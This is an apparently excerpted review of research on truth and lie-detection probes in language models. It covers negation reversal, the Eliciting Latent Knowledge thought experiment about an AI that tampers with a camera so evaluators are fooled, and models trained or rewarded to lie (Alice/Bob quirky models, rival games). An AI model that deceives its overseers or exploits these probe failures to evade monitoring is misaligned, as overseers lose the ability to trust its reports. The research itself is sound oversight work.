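Two ways to avoid the reversal are to read a deeper layer and to include negated statements in the training data. G and P always rise and fall together in affirmative statements, so adding more of these can't help a probe tell the two apart. Adding negated statements can, because G and P don't rise and fall together across both kinds of statement.

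Bürger and colleagues built TTPD, a probe based on this principle that learns both directions from simple labelled statements. According to *Truth is Universal*, TTPD classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. On scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself lied after some preliminary context, TTPD reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark also improved transfer by adding negated statements about cities to the training set. Most of the improvement was on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words, a topic absent from the training data.

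Neither remedy worked for Levinstein and Herrmann. They probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where one would expect the general direction to dominate, but accuracy on negated facts was still below chance. Adding the affirmative versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised that accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

One possible explanation is that negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data (550, against more than 16,000 affirmative ones), so a probe could get them wrong and still fit the training set well. The model was also older than the one Poulis and colleagues used, the probes were neural networks with several layers, and the statements were much more varied than sentences about cities built from one template. An accuracy of 37% is far from a complete reversal, which suggests that these probes had picked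 up a mixture of features. So a failure that Poulis and colleagues found only in early layers can also appear in late layers, at least in this model with this kind of probe.

Model size may matter too. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in LLaMA-2-70B the direction was the same for both. A small model may therefore reach its last layer before it forms a direction that works for both.

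### Answers the model has to compute

Linear probes do poorly on arithmetic and counting in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for single facts are nearly perfect well before layer 12, but at that layer Poulis and colleagues got an AUROC of only about 0.65 for sums with one operation. By layer 25, the probe for these sums works well. This fits other research they cite, which locates arithmetic in the middle and late layers.

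One experiment tested what made counting hard by varying the number of cities in the list. The probe was almost perfect with two cities, much worse with three, and only slightly worse again with four and five. The difficulty therefore seems to come from counting itself rather than from the number of facts to look up.

A probe limited to early layers fails in two different ways. On negated facts, it confidently labels true statements false and false statements true. On sums, it gives no useful answer because the model has not yet computed the result. Testing on held-out sums from the same dataset is enough to reveal the failure on sums, but the failure on negated facts only appears when the test includes a type of statement that was missing from the training data.

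Late layers don't make every computed answer readable. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting five cities had an AUROC of 0.82 on that task, while one trained on counting two cities scored only 0.57 on it. A probe trained on two-operation sums stayed below 0.65 on three-operation ones. Poulis and colleagues did not check which statements the models could judge correctly, so it is hard to tell whether the belief is unreadable in these cases or doesn't exist. They also point out that the models might encode truth nonlinearly or across several positions, whereas the probes read only the last token, and that harder statements are also longer.

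Some of the information that becomes readable in late layers is shared across tasks. The probe trained on one-operation sums at layer 25 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, although its training data contained no sentences about cities. This is better evidence for a general truth direction than transfer between two sets of city statements, because sums contain no associations between cities and countries that the probe could have learned.

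Other studies find similar delays for statements that take more processing. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, true and false statements separated later when each statement joined two claims with "and". *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on simple templates peaked at layer 14. On a harder collection with "and", "or" and open-domain facts, it peaked at layer 16 and then declined. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a longer delay in a task where the model had to infer what was true, with the probe at chance through layer 16. Scores in two evaluations on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model peaked at 0.87 and 0.96, although scores of 1.000 were common elsewhere in the study.

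### The effect of asking

All these depths depend on the prompt. Most truth-probe studies give the model a bare statement and record its activations. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it.

Adding the question changed the probes a great deal. For the three simplest city tasks, the directions learned with and without the question were almost at right angles in places. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when tested on statements with the question. In some tasks, the question also delayed the point at which probes could read truth, most clearly for counting two cities.

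Adding a question also improved transfer. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to simple facts without a question, but its average AUROC on them was 0.96 with one. Different wordings of the question led to similar directions, so the exact phrasing matters less than the request for a judgement. As a control, Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." This also shifted the directions, but by less, and it didn't improve transfer in the same way.

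A layer that works when the model only reads a text may therefore be the wrong one when the model has to evaluate that text. Belief probes are often meant for a third situation, conversations in which the model answers questions.

### The best layer differs between models

Across studies, probes are usually most accurate in the middle layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found a peak there for every model and dataset it tested. But the middle covers a wide range of layers, and the exact position of the peak varies with the model and the task.

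In 2026 the clearest comparison came from work on hallucinations, the false statements that models produce as if they were fact. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models of similar size the same factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets and trained a probe at every layer. The table sets their results beside those of two other studies:

| Study | Model | Test statements | Best layer |
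|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Factual and hallucinated answers | 14 |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Factual and hallucinated answers | 16 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Factual and hallucinated answers | 18 |
| *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* | Llama-3.1-8B | Simple templates | 14 |
| *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* | Llama-3.1-8B | Logical forms and open-domain facts | 16 |
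| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7b | Statements on unseen topics | 20 |
| Azaria and Mitchell | LLaMA2-7b | Statements on unseen topics | 16 |

The best layer still differs between models when measured as a fraction of depth. In the hallucination study, it is 44% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), 50% through Mistral-7B (32 layers) and 64% through Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers).

The peaks are broad, however. On one of the three datasets, Lee and colleagues found that layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B all scored above 0.93, with a best score of 0.943. Small differences between published best layers may therefore mean little. The scores also come from test answers of the same kind as the training answers, so they show where a probe is most accurate but not where it transfers. The negation results suggest that these may be different layers.

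Azaria and Mitchell tried only five layers, from the middle of each 32-layer model to its end. In LLaMA2-7b, accuracy was highest at layer 16, the shallowest they tried (83%, against 71% at the last layer), so an earlier layer might have done better.

Azaria and Mitchell also found that the best layer depends on who wrote the statement. On 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7b itself, layer 28 reached 71% accuracy and layer 20, which had been the best layer earlier, reached 66%, with a cut-off tuned on part of the data. They had no explanation for the change, though late layers may reflect what a model is about to write as well as its beliefs.

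Some models may not have a good early or middle layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) measured how far apart true and false statements lie at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-2-7B, the two groups did not separate clearly in the early-middle layers, where Marks and Tegmark had seen separation emerge rapidly in the larger LLaMA-2-13B. The truth directions the paper did find in Llama-2-7B varied by subject area.

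### One truth direction or several?

Failures of transfer have led some researchers to doubt that models have any general representation of truth. For example, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), by Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, reports that truth directions learned on different tasks are at right angles to each other. This would mean that a probe trained on one task detects a notion of truth specific to that task.

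*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probe's failure to transfer does not show that the model lacks a general truth direction, because training may not have found it. Likewise, good transfer between some tasks does not rule out other directions that are highly specific. The paper proposes that models encode truth along a spectrum from general to narrow.

The layer-by-layer results support the objection. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the truth directions for affirmative and negated city statements are opposite, which might suggest that the model represents truth in two incompatible ways. In the middle layers, however, one probe works on both. Poulis and colleagues also compared each probe with probes for the same task at other layers. For the four easiest city tasks, the early directions differed from one another, while the late ones were similar, as if the model had computed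 its answer by then. The directions converged much less for arithmetic and harder counting. Finding unrelated truth directions at a single layer therefore doesn't count against a general direction unless the result also holds at other depths.

Transfer also depends on the training data, so depth does not explain every failure. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on that dataset but 54% on eight others, barely above chance. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unseen tasks to about 70%, and an average of ten examples from each dataset was enough for high performance. Adding datasets helped more than adding examples, as one would expect if probes fail mainly because they learn shortcuts.

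In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses they collected from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Two years earlier, Bürger, who also co-authored this study, had reported 95% accuracy on realistic lies. The study describes current lie-detection probes as "far from reliable" and calls for training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts.

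## Do later layers hold the model's belief or what it is about to say?

Most of the experiments so far probed models that were only reading a statement. When a model is about to answer a question, its layers also have to prepare the answer. The model computes its next word from the last layer's activation at the last position, so that activation must contain whatever the model is about to say. When the model is honest, its answer matches its belief, so a probe trained on honest answers could be detecting either one. They differ only when the model says something it does not believe, which is the situation people want belief probes for.

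### The diamond and the camera

The case for reading earlier layers began as a thought experiment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions whose videos they will like. Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the predicted video still looks good.

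The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere to predict what a tampered camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A belief probe is a very simple reporter. People provide the training answers, and they can only label cases where they are confident about what happened.

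Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every case that people can judge correctly, but disagree when the tampering is too good for a person to notice. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake.

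A belief probe that reads the answer a model is about to give fails in a similar way to the human simulator, which relies on the predicted video. The probe relies on the model's output, so it is correct only when that output is correct.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept. The theorem applies to strategies that do not favour any agent over an equally capable one. Limiting which activations a reporter can read does favour some agents over equally capable ones, so the theorem does not rule out this approach.

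### Charging a reporter for what it reads

The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes. It has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues call the video a "downstream" variable and consider it suspicious if a reporter depends on it. They suggest letting the reporter choose which activations to read, but charging it for all the computation that went into them:

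training loss = error on the labelled questions + λ × (computation behind what it reads + its own computation)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read the raw inputs with almost no penalty and redo the predictor's work itself. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to attaching a question-answering component to every layer of a neural network and preferring the ones that branch off early.

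Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. Say the predictor works through these events in 100 steps, determining the theft at step 40 and the rip at step 90. The direct translator can answer "No, the diamond is gone" at step 40. The human simulator can't give that answer until step 90, when it becomes clear that a person will notice. The human simulator therefore gets a larger penalty, so training should favour the direct translator.

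Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample in which the order is different. A skilled robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. With made-up step numbers again, the two cases compare like this:

| Case | Predictor settles what happens to the diamond | Predictor settles what people will believe |
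|---|---|---|
| Fake screen that later rips | Step 40 | Step 90 |
| Camera tampered with first | Step 40 | Step 20 |

A reporter could instead answer "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. In the second case, it stops at step 20, incurs half the direct translator's computation penalty and gives the wrong answer. Training would not correct this error, because in the labelled cases what people confidently believe is also true. If the shortcut saves any computation on the training set, the penalty can even favour this reporter.

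The counterexample assumes that the predictor is so large that stopping early is worth the effort of searching for a reason to stop, and that the training data includes cases where the shortcut saves time. Christiano and colleagues chose these pessimistic assumptions deliberately because they wanted a method that works in the worst case. They argue that a model can compute what it will show people before it computes what is true, so reading early activations doesn't guarantee honesty. They don't claim that early activations are usually a bad choice.

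### Other restrictions on the reporter

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals, several of which restricted the reporter's access in other ways. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each type of restriction. If the reporter chooses what to read case by case, the tampering example applies again, because predicting what people will believe may take fewer activations than determining what is true. Giving the reporter a random subset of the activations has a similar problem. If human simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, almost every subset that allows translation will also allow simulation.

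Another option is to fix a small set of activations in advance, as the builder of a belief probe does by choosing a layer and a token position. However, a predictor may have no fixed place for a given kind of fact. It might store claims in a list in the order it identified them, so a reporter that always read the same entry would find different kinds of facts there on different inputs. The success of linear probes on simple statements suggests that current language models store some facts in predictable places, but this may not hold for more complicated facts.

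There is also an argument for the opposite restriction, showing reporters only the downstream layers. These layers should hold the predictor's more abstract conclusions about the diamond. A direct translator needs only those conclusions, but a human simulator would have to build its own model of how people think, because it couldn't reuse the predictor's detailed modelling of the rest of the world. But the predicted video is also downstream, and it is the main thing a human simulator needs. The restriction would therefore help only if simulating people from the video took more work than translating.

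### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing these ideas. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". They trained each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

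Bob's answers are not simply the opposite of Alice's. He follows a rule that is sometimes right:

| Question | What determines Bob's answer |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Whether the stated result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's largest city |
| Did this person write this book? | Whether the author's first name is right |
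| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never" |

For "23 + 41 = 64", a model answers "True" to Alice's version and "False" to Bob's. For "23 + 41 = 74", it does the reverse. For "23 + 41 = 90", it answers "False" to both.

Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes at every layer, using only prompts with Alice's name. In these prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could fit the labels by reading either one. Neither the training data nor a test on new Alice questions can show which one the probe has learned.

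The Bob prompts can show whether later layers hold the model's belief or what it is about to say. On those prompts, for questions where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that tracks the truth has an AUROC near 1, while one that tracks the answer the model is about to give has an AUROC near 0.

The algebra is the same as for negated statements, with a direction for the coming answer in place of the polarity direction. A probe trained on Alice's prompts should therefore classify Bob's correctly where the truth direction is longer and reverse their labels where the answer direction is longer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* makes the same comparison between the two problems. If a model works out the truth before it prepares its answer, the probe should transfer well in the middle layers and poorly in later ones.

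### Transfer through the layers

Mallen and colleagues found that probes on early layers picked up little information. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer in Bob's prompts, even though the model was about to give a different one. In later layers, transfer became less predictable, and some probes followed the model's output instead.

The middle-layer probes were trained without any Bob prompts, so whatever they detect must be represented in much the same way in both contexts. Mallen and colleagues call this context-independent knowledge, meaning a representation of the correct answer that persists when the model has been trained to output something else. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and testing them on Alice's. These probes did not simply track the model's output either, which supports the same conclusion.

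The result fits the reasoning behind the penalty for downstream variables, since probes gave more honest answers in the earlier of the two informative regions. But it doesn't fully test that reasoning. Mallen and colleagues compared layers without penalizing the probes for computation, and a probe tied to one layer can't stop early on some questions and late on others, as the reporter in the counterexample does. The counterexample could still arise in a model like theirs because, for pairs of sentences, Bob's answer depends only on spotting a negation, which may take fewer layers than working out what the sentences imply.

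### How much of the gap the probes recovered

To measure the benefit of a probe, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance it recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a final-layer probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of one trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. A probe would score 0 if it did no better than reading Bob's answers, and 1 if it worked as well on Bob's prompts as a truth probe does on Alice's.

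The best method recovered 89% of the gap when it moved from Alice's prompts to Bob's. It used contrast pairs, reading the activations for both possible answers side by side and applying logistic regression to the combined numbers. Mallen and colleagues then made the test harder by training probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can only check a model's easy answers. The same method had an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87:

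(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

The figure is 75% before rounding. The floor is close to 0.5 rather than 0 because Bob's rules are sometimes right, so his answers carry little information about the truth. Ordinary logistic regression on a single activation recovered 68%, and difference-in-means recovered 69%.

The averages combine very different results across subjects. The best method recovered 92% of the gap for questions about hemispheres and for the sentiment of reviews, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. The figure for capitals was −103%, which means little because the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes about capitals, leaving almost no gap to recover. The floor there was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so a probe only four points below the floor would score −100%.

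These percentages also depend on reading the right layer, which Mallen and colleagues chose with a rule that favours early layers. Someone building a probe with only Alice's prompts would have had little warning of a bad choice, because among the probes trained on labels, a high score on Alice's easy questions did not reliably predict a high score on Bob's hard ones.

Probes trained without labels behaved differently. One such method, CCS, looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to about one. It rarely followed the model's output, and its score on Alice's questions predicted its score on Bob's well. But it was less accurate to begin with and recovered only 54% of the gap. Adding Bob's prompts to its training data reduced this to 15%, although CCS needs no labels and so should in principle have been able to use those prompts.

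### Truth at the final layer

A probe on a late layer could miss the truth because the model has discarded it by then, or because the truth is still there but the probe has learned something else. To distinguish these explanations, Mallen and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the final layer in Bob's prompts, using the correct answers as labels. Its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe in Alice's prompts. The truth was therefore nearly as easy to read from the final layer when the model was about to give Bob's answer as when it was about to give Alice's.

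The later layers still held the truth, but the Alice-trained probes had picked out the model's coming answer, which fitted their training data equally well. Restricting the probes to earlier layers helped because it removed this competing signal. The shortcut in the worked example also fits the training data as well as the truth does, so removing it helps for the same reason.

Labelled examples of the model being wrong would also solve the problem, without any restriction on layers. But someone monitoring a new model may have no such examples, because to label one they would have to know that the model had answered against its own knowledge.

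Mallen and colleagues' models are also small and simple compared with current ones, and their falsehoods depended on a single word. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the names "Alice" and "Bob" with sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like names in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. This made it harder for anomaly detectors to tell the two groups of prompts apart, so the earlier detectors had probably relied on the name. This is less of a problem for the truth probes, because a linear probe that reacts to the name "Bob" shifts its score by about the same amount for every Bob prompt, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

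How the model was trained to give false answers may matter more. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the share of the gap recovered by their best method fell from 76% to 69% (excluding the largest model). Johnston and colleagues found that, for some combinations of model and dataset, the model never learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so it can be hard to train a model to give the false answers at all.

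### Models rewarded for lying

*The Truth Was Never Gone* extends the test to models that learned to lie because lying earned a reward. Each prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the speaker claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model earns a reward for telling an ally the truth and for telling a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that links letters to bits changes every time, so a probe can't succeed by matching each letter to a fixed bit.

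After training, Google's Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time. Probes trained only on conversations with allies worked on conversations with rivals in the middle layers but gave reversed answers in later ones. In one training run, the probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The average at the last layer across three runs was 0.006. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, using the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 4 through the last layer.

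This is a sharper version of Mallen and colleagues' result. The reversal is more complete partly because of the design, since the answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth. For any probe trained on allies alone:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 therefore detects the prescribed lie with an AUROC of 0.994. Anyone who saw only the first number might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

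The safe range of layers differs between models. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on the same task, the ally-trained probe reached 1.000 only at layers 10 to 13 of 32 and had fallen to 0.000 by layer 18. The reversal came about 60% of the way through the network in Gemma, but was complete by 56% in Llama.

A late layer does not always cause a reversal, either. Two models failed to learn the intended lies and gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, but their ally-trained probes still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 at the last layer. One would expect this if the probes combined the truth with the coming answer, because a constant answer shifts all the scores equally, so their order still depends on the truth.

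In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to lie rather than trained to. Two probes, fitted under slightly different instructions, read the same last-layer activations. Both were perfect on allies, but on rivals their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. Since the layer was the same, something about the examples used for fitting determined which signal each probe picked up.

The game has a serious weakness as a test of belief because the prompt states the secret bit, so a successful probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In a variant, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. For Qwen2.5-14B under instructions to lie, probes trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 32 onwards, while a probe trained only on allies had 0.285 at layer 40. This pattern is similar to the one in the original game but weaker, and the model lied to rivals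 in only 64% of trials. All attempts to train a model to lie reliably about a bit it had to infer failed.

The probes trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from separating truth from the answer the model was about to give. Their success still shows that the true bit was readable in the last layer.

### Coming answers in the middle layers

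Middle layers may hold the model's coming answer as well as its beliefs, which would make it harder to choose a layer for reading beliefs. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to label statements "True" or "False" under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Linear probes predicted the coming label under all three, and were most accurate at or before the halfway point of the layers in both models.

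This does not prove that the model already represented its lie by then. The probes were fitted separately for each instruction, and under the deceptive one Llama-3.1-8B labelled only about 10% of affirmative statements correctly, so its answers were nearly the opposite of the truth. A probe could predict them by reading the truth and reversing the sign, even if the model did not yet represent its coming answer. Bob's rules avoid this ambiguity because they agree with the truth often but not always.

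*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers to multiple-choice questions of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which write out long working before they answer. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance. Attention probes, which learn to weight and combine activations from many tokens, succeeded on the second half of the layers in DeepSeek-R1 and the last three-quarters in GPT-OSS.

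The paper describes these probes as reading the model's belief, but their training labels were the answers the model went on to give. If a model reasons its way to one answer and then deliberately gives another, nothing in this training would lead the probe to report the first. The experiment shows that, in two large models, probes can read the coming answer well before the last layer. It doesn't show whether the same layers also contain a separate belief that would stay the same when the model lies.

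### Larger models playing a role

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it played historical characters. A model playing Darwin, for example, will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether. Sturgeon and colleagues trained truth probes on ordinary facts and scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

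Training the model on 300 in-character answers for each role made it take on the character's identity almost every time. Yet the probe's scores for falsehoods that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. The probe read layer 56 of 80, so scores from a fairly late layer can stay close to the truth while the model's answers change.

The position of the probe may explain some of this. Sturgeon and colleagues read the last token of a statement, whereas the quirky-model probes read the point just before the model answered. A late layer is less likely to contain a "True" or "False" answer if nobody has asked for one. Their result is good evidence that role-play left the model's view of the facts largely intact, but weaker evidence that beliefs can be read safely from late layers when the model is answering a question.

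Other training did move the probe's scores. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious more generally. In a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to show this effect, the probe's scores for false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained on in-character answers. The probe and the output moved together here, which is consistent with a faithful probe, since its scores should change if training has changed what the model believes.

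*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* separates truth from the expected answer in another way, using models with up to 70 billion parameters. One of its datasets pairs true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the true statements go against what the user expects. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth transferred to the other four but did poorly on this dataset and on flattering falsehoods. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. This agrees with the results from Bob's prompts and the rival conversations, where training on examples that separated truth from the expected answer also let probes read the truth.

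None of these studies repeats the Alice and Bob experiment layer by layer in a large reasoning model. The evidence for the claim that middle layers are safer to probe when a model is about to lie still comes mainly from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and from lies that researchers trained or instructed them to tell.

### Disagreement without a lie

In all the experiments with Bob and the rivals, researchers knew why the model's answer was wrong. When the reason is unknown, a disagreement between a probe and a model's answer does not by itself show that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that most such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, had more ordinary causes.

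They compared the probability that a model gave each answer with the probability from a linear probe on the model's final layer. The probes were more accurate on all three question sets. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% and the model 61.8% on general yes-or-no questions, while on CREAK, a set of factual claims, the probe scored 71.0% and the model 50.4%.

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. A source is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. The models often gave high probabilities to wrong answers, while the probes gave intermediate probabilities on the same questions. In such cases the probe may lean towards the right answer, but it has not detected a firm belief that contradicts the model's output.

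In other cases, the probe and the model each did better on different questions. On science questions, GPT-J was 84.1% accurate and its probe 88.6%, but using a weighted average of their probabilities raised accuracy to 90.5%. This gain suggests that the model's answers contained information the probe missed, and were not only a distorted version of what the probe read.

Liu and colleagues used "deception" only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, without implying that the model intended to deceive. Such cases were common only in CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. The probes had another advantage because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its answers were more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three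 sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points.

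## How should a layer be chosen, and how much does it matter?

Someone building a belief probe usually has labelled examples of easy or honest cases and wants to use the probe on unlabelled cases. The labelled examples can show which layer works best on similar cases. Choosing a layer for the unlabelled cases requires a further assumption, which is different for each selection rule in use.

### Rules that use only the training data

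The simplest rule is to train a probe at every layer, score each one on held-out examples of the same kind and keep the layer with the highest score. *DRIFT* (2026) compared hallucination detectors at every layer of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B and found the best AUROC, 0.877, around layer 20. The rule assumes that the layer where the label is easiest to predict in training conditions is also the best layer for reading the belief under other conditions. This assumption can fail, as in the Alice and Bob experiment, where a late-layer probe can predict Alice's labels equally well from the truth or from the answer the model is about to give.

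A cheaper rule needs no probe. At each layer, it compares the gap between the average true and the average false statement with the spread inside each group, and it picks the layer with the largest ratio:

ratio = between-class variance / within-class variance

In the earlier worked example, the ratio is 1 for the belief feature and 4 for the shortcut, so this rule would also favour a layer where the shortcut is prominent.

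*Probing the Geometry of Truth* chose layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B using the variance ratio, a method it credits partly to Bürger and colleagues. It then trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer. The probes transferred on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper attributes the inconsistency to the weaker models rather than to the probes.

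The choice of layer could also explain the middle result. Poulis and colleagues found that the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions were equally strong at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, so a probe trained there on affirmative statements should be close to chance on negated ones. The same model might have passed on more topics a few layers deeper. Poulis and colleagues also found that the variance ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks in their own set.

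*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) automates the search with a similar measure of separability and Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next layer to try. This reduces the number of trials, but the goal is still to find the layer that best separates the training data.

### Patching

Patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes, as in the experiment with Toronto and Chicago. Marks and Tegmark used that experiment to choose a layer as well as a token position. Among the full-stop activations that influenced the output, they probed the one in the deepest layer, which was layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B. Copying the full stop's activation at a later layer probably has little effect because the model has already moved the relevant information to the positions after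 it.

Patching gives evidence about whether the model uses an activation, which a validation score can't do because a probe may read information that the model ignores. But patching copies the whole activation, so it doesn't show which part mattered. Marks and Tegmark still had to judge which of the influential activations represented the truth of the statement. They also asked the model for a verdict in the patching prompt but trained their probes on bare statements, and asking for a verdict can change the depth at which truth becomes readable.

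The exact layer mattered little in Marks and Tegmark's plots, which showed similar patterns at any layer from the early-middle to the late-middle part of the model.

### A fixed depth

Someone building probes for many models may skip the search for the best layer and probe each model at the same fraction of its depth. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie detector 70% of the way through a small Qwen model, and Hollinsworth and colleagues set all six of their layers by fixed fractions of depth. This choice uses no labels, so it cannot overfit. However, it assumes that different models do the same processing at the same relative depth.

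Published results give little support for choosing a layer at any particular fraction of a model's depth. In versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer for detecting hallucinations was 64% of the way through in the study by Lee and colleagues, about 71% in *DRIFT* and 85% in *Detection Without Correction* (2026). Among the seven models in *Detection Without Correction*, the shallowest best layer was 9% of the way through, in GPT-2 Small, excluding an embedding-layer result that the paper describes as a possible error.

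*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) suggests counting back from the last layer instead. In three Qwen3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers, the median best layer at one token position was 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end, respectively, while its fractional depth rose from 0.68 to 0.83. But the distance from the end still depended on the data, and at the same token position it was 15 layers for general-knowledge questions and 9 for medical ones.

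### Choosing on the target data

Another approach is to test every layer on the data where the probe will be used and report the best one. This shows that some layer works, but not that a builder could have found it without the correct answers for that data.

Some of the resulting advantage is luck. Suppose five layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured score will average about 0.835. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the bias in practice is usually smaller.

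The advantage is much larger when layers really differ. For example, the probes trained on allies and tested on rivals could score 1 at one layer and 0 at another.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used layer 33 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B because probes there transferred best, on average, between kinds of truth such as logical and fictional. It then reported transfer between those same kinds, so these scores may be slightly too high. The choice of layer did not use results on flattering falsehoods, so it did not inflate the scores on them, but those scores might be poor partly because of the layer. In most of the models tested, transfer between flattering falsehoods and the other kinds peaked twice, once in the middle layers and once in the late layers.

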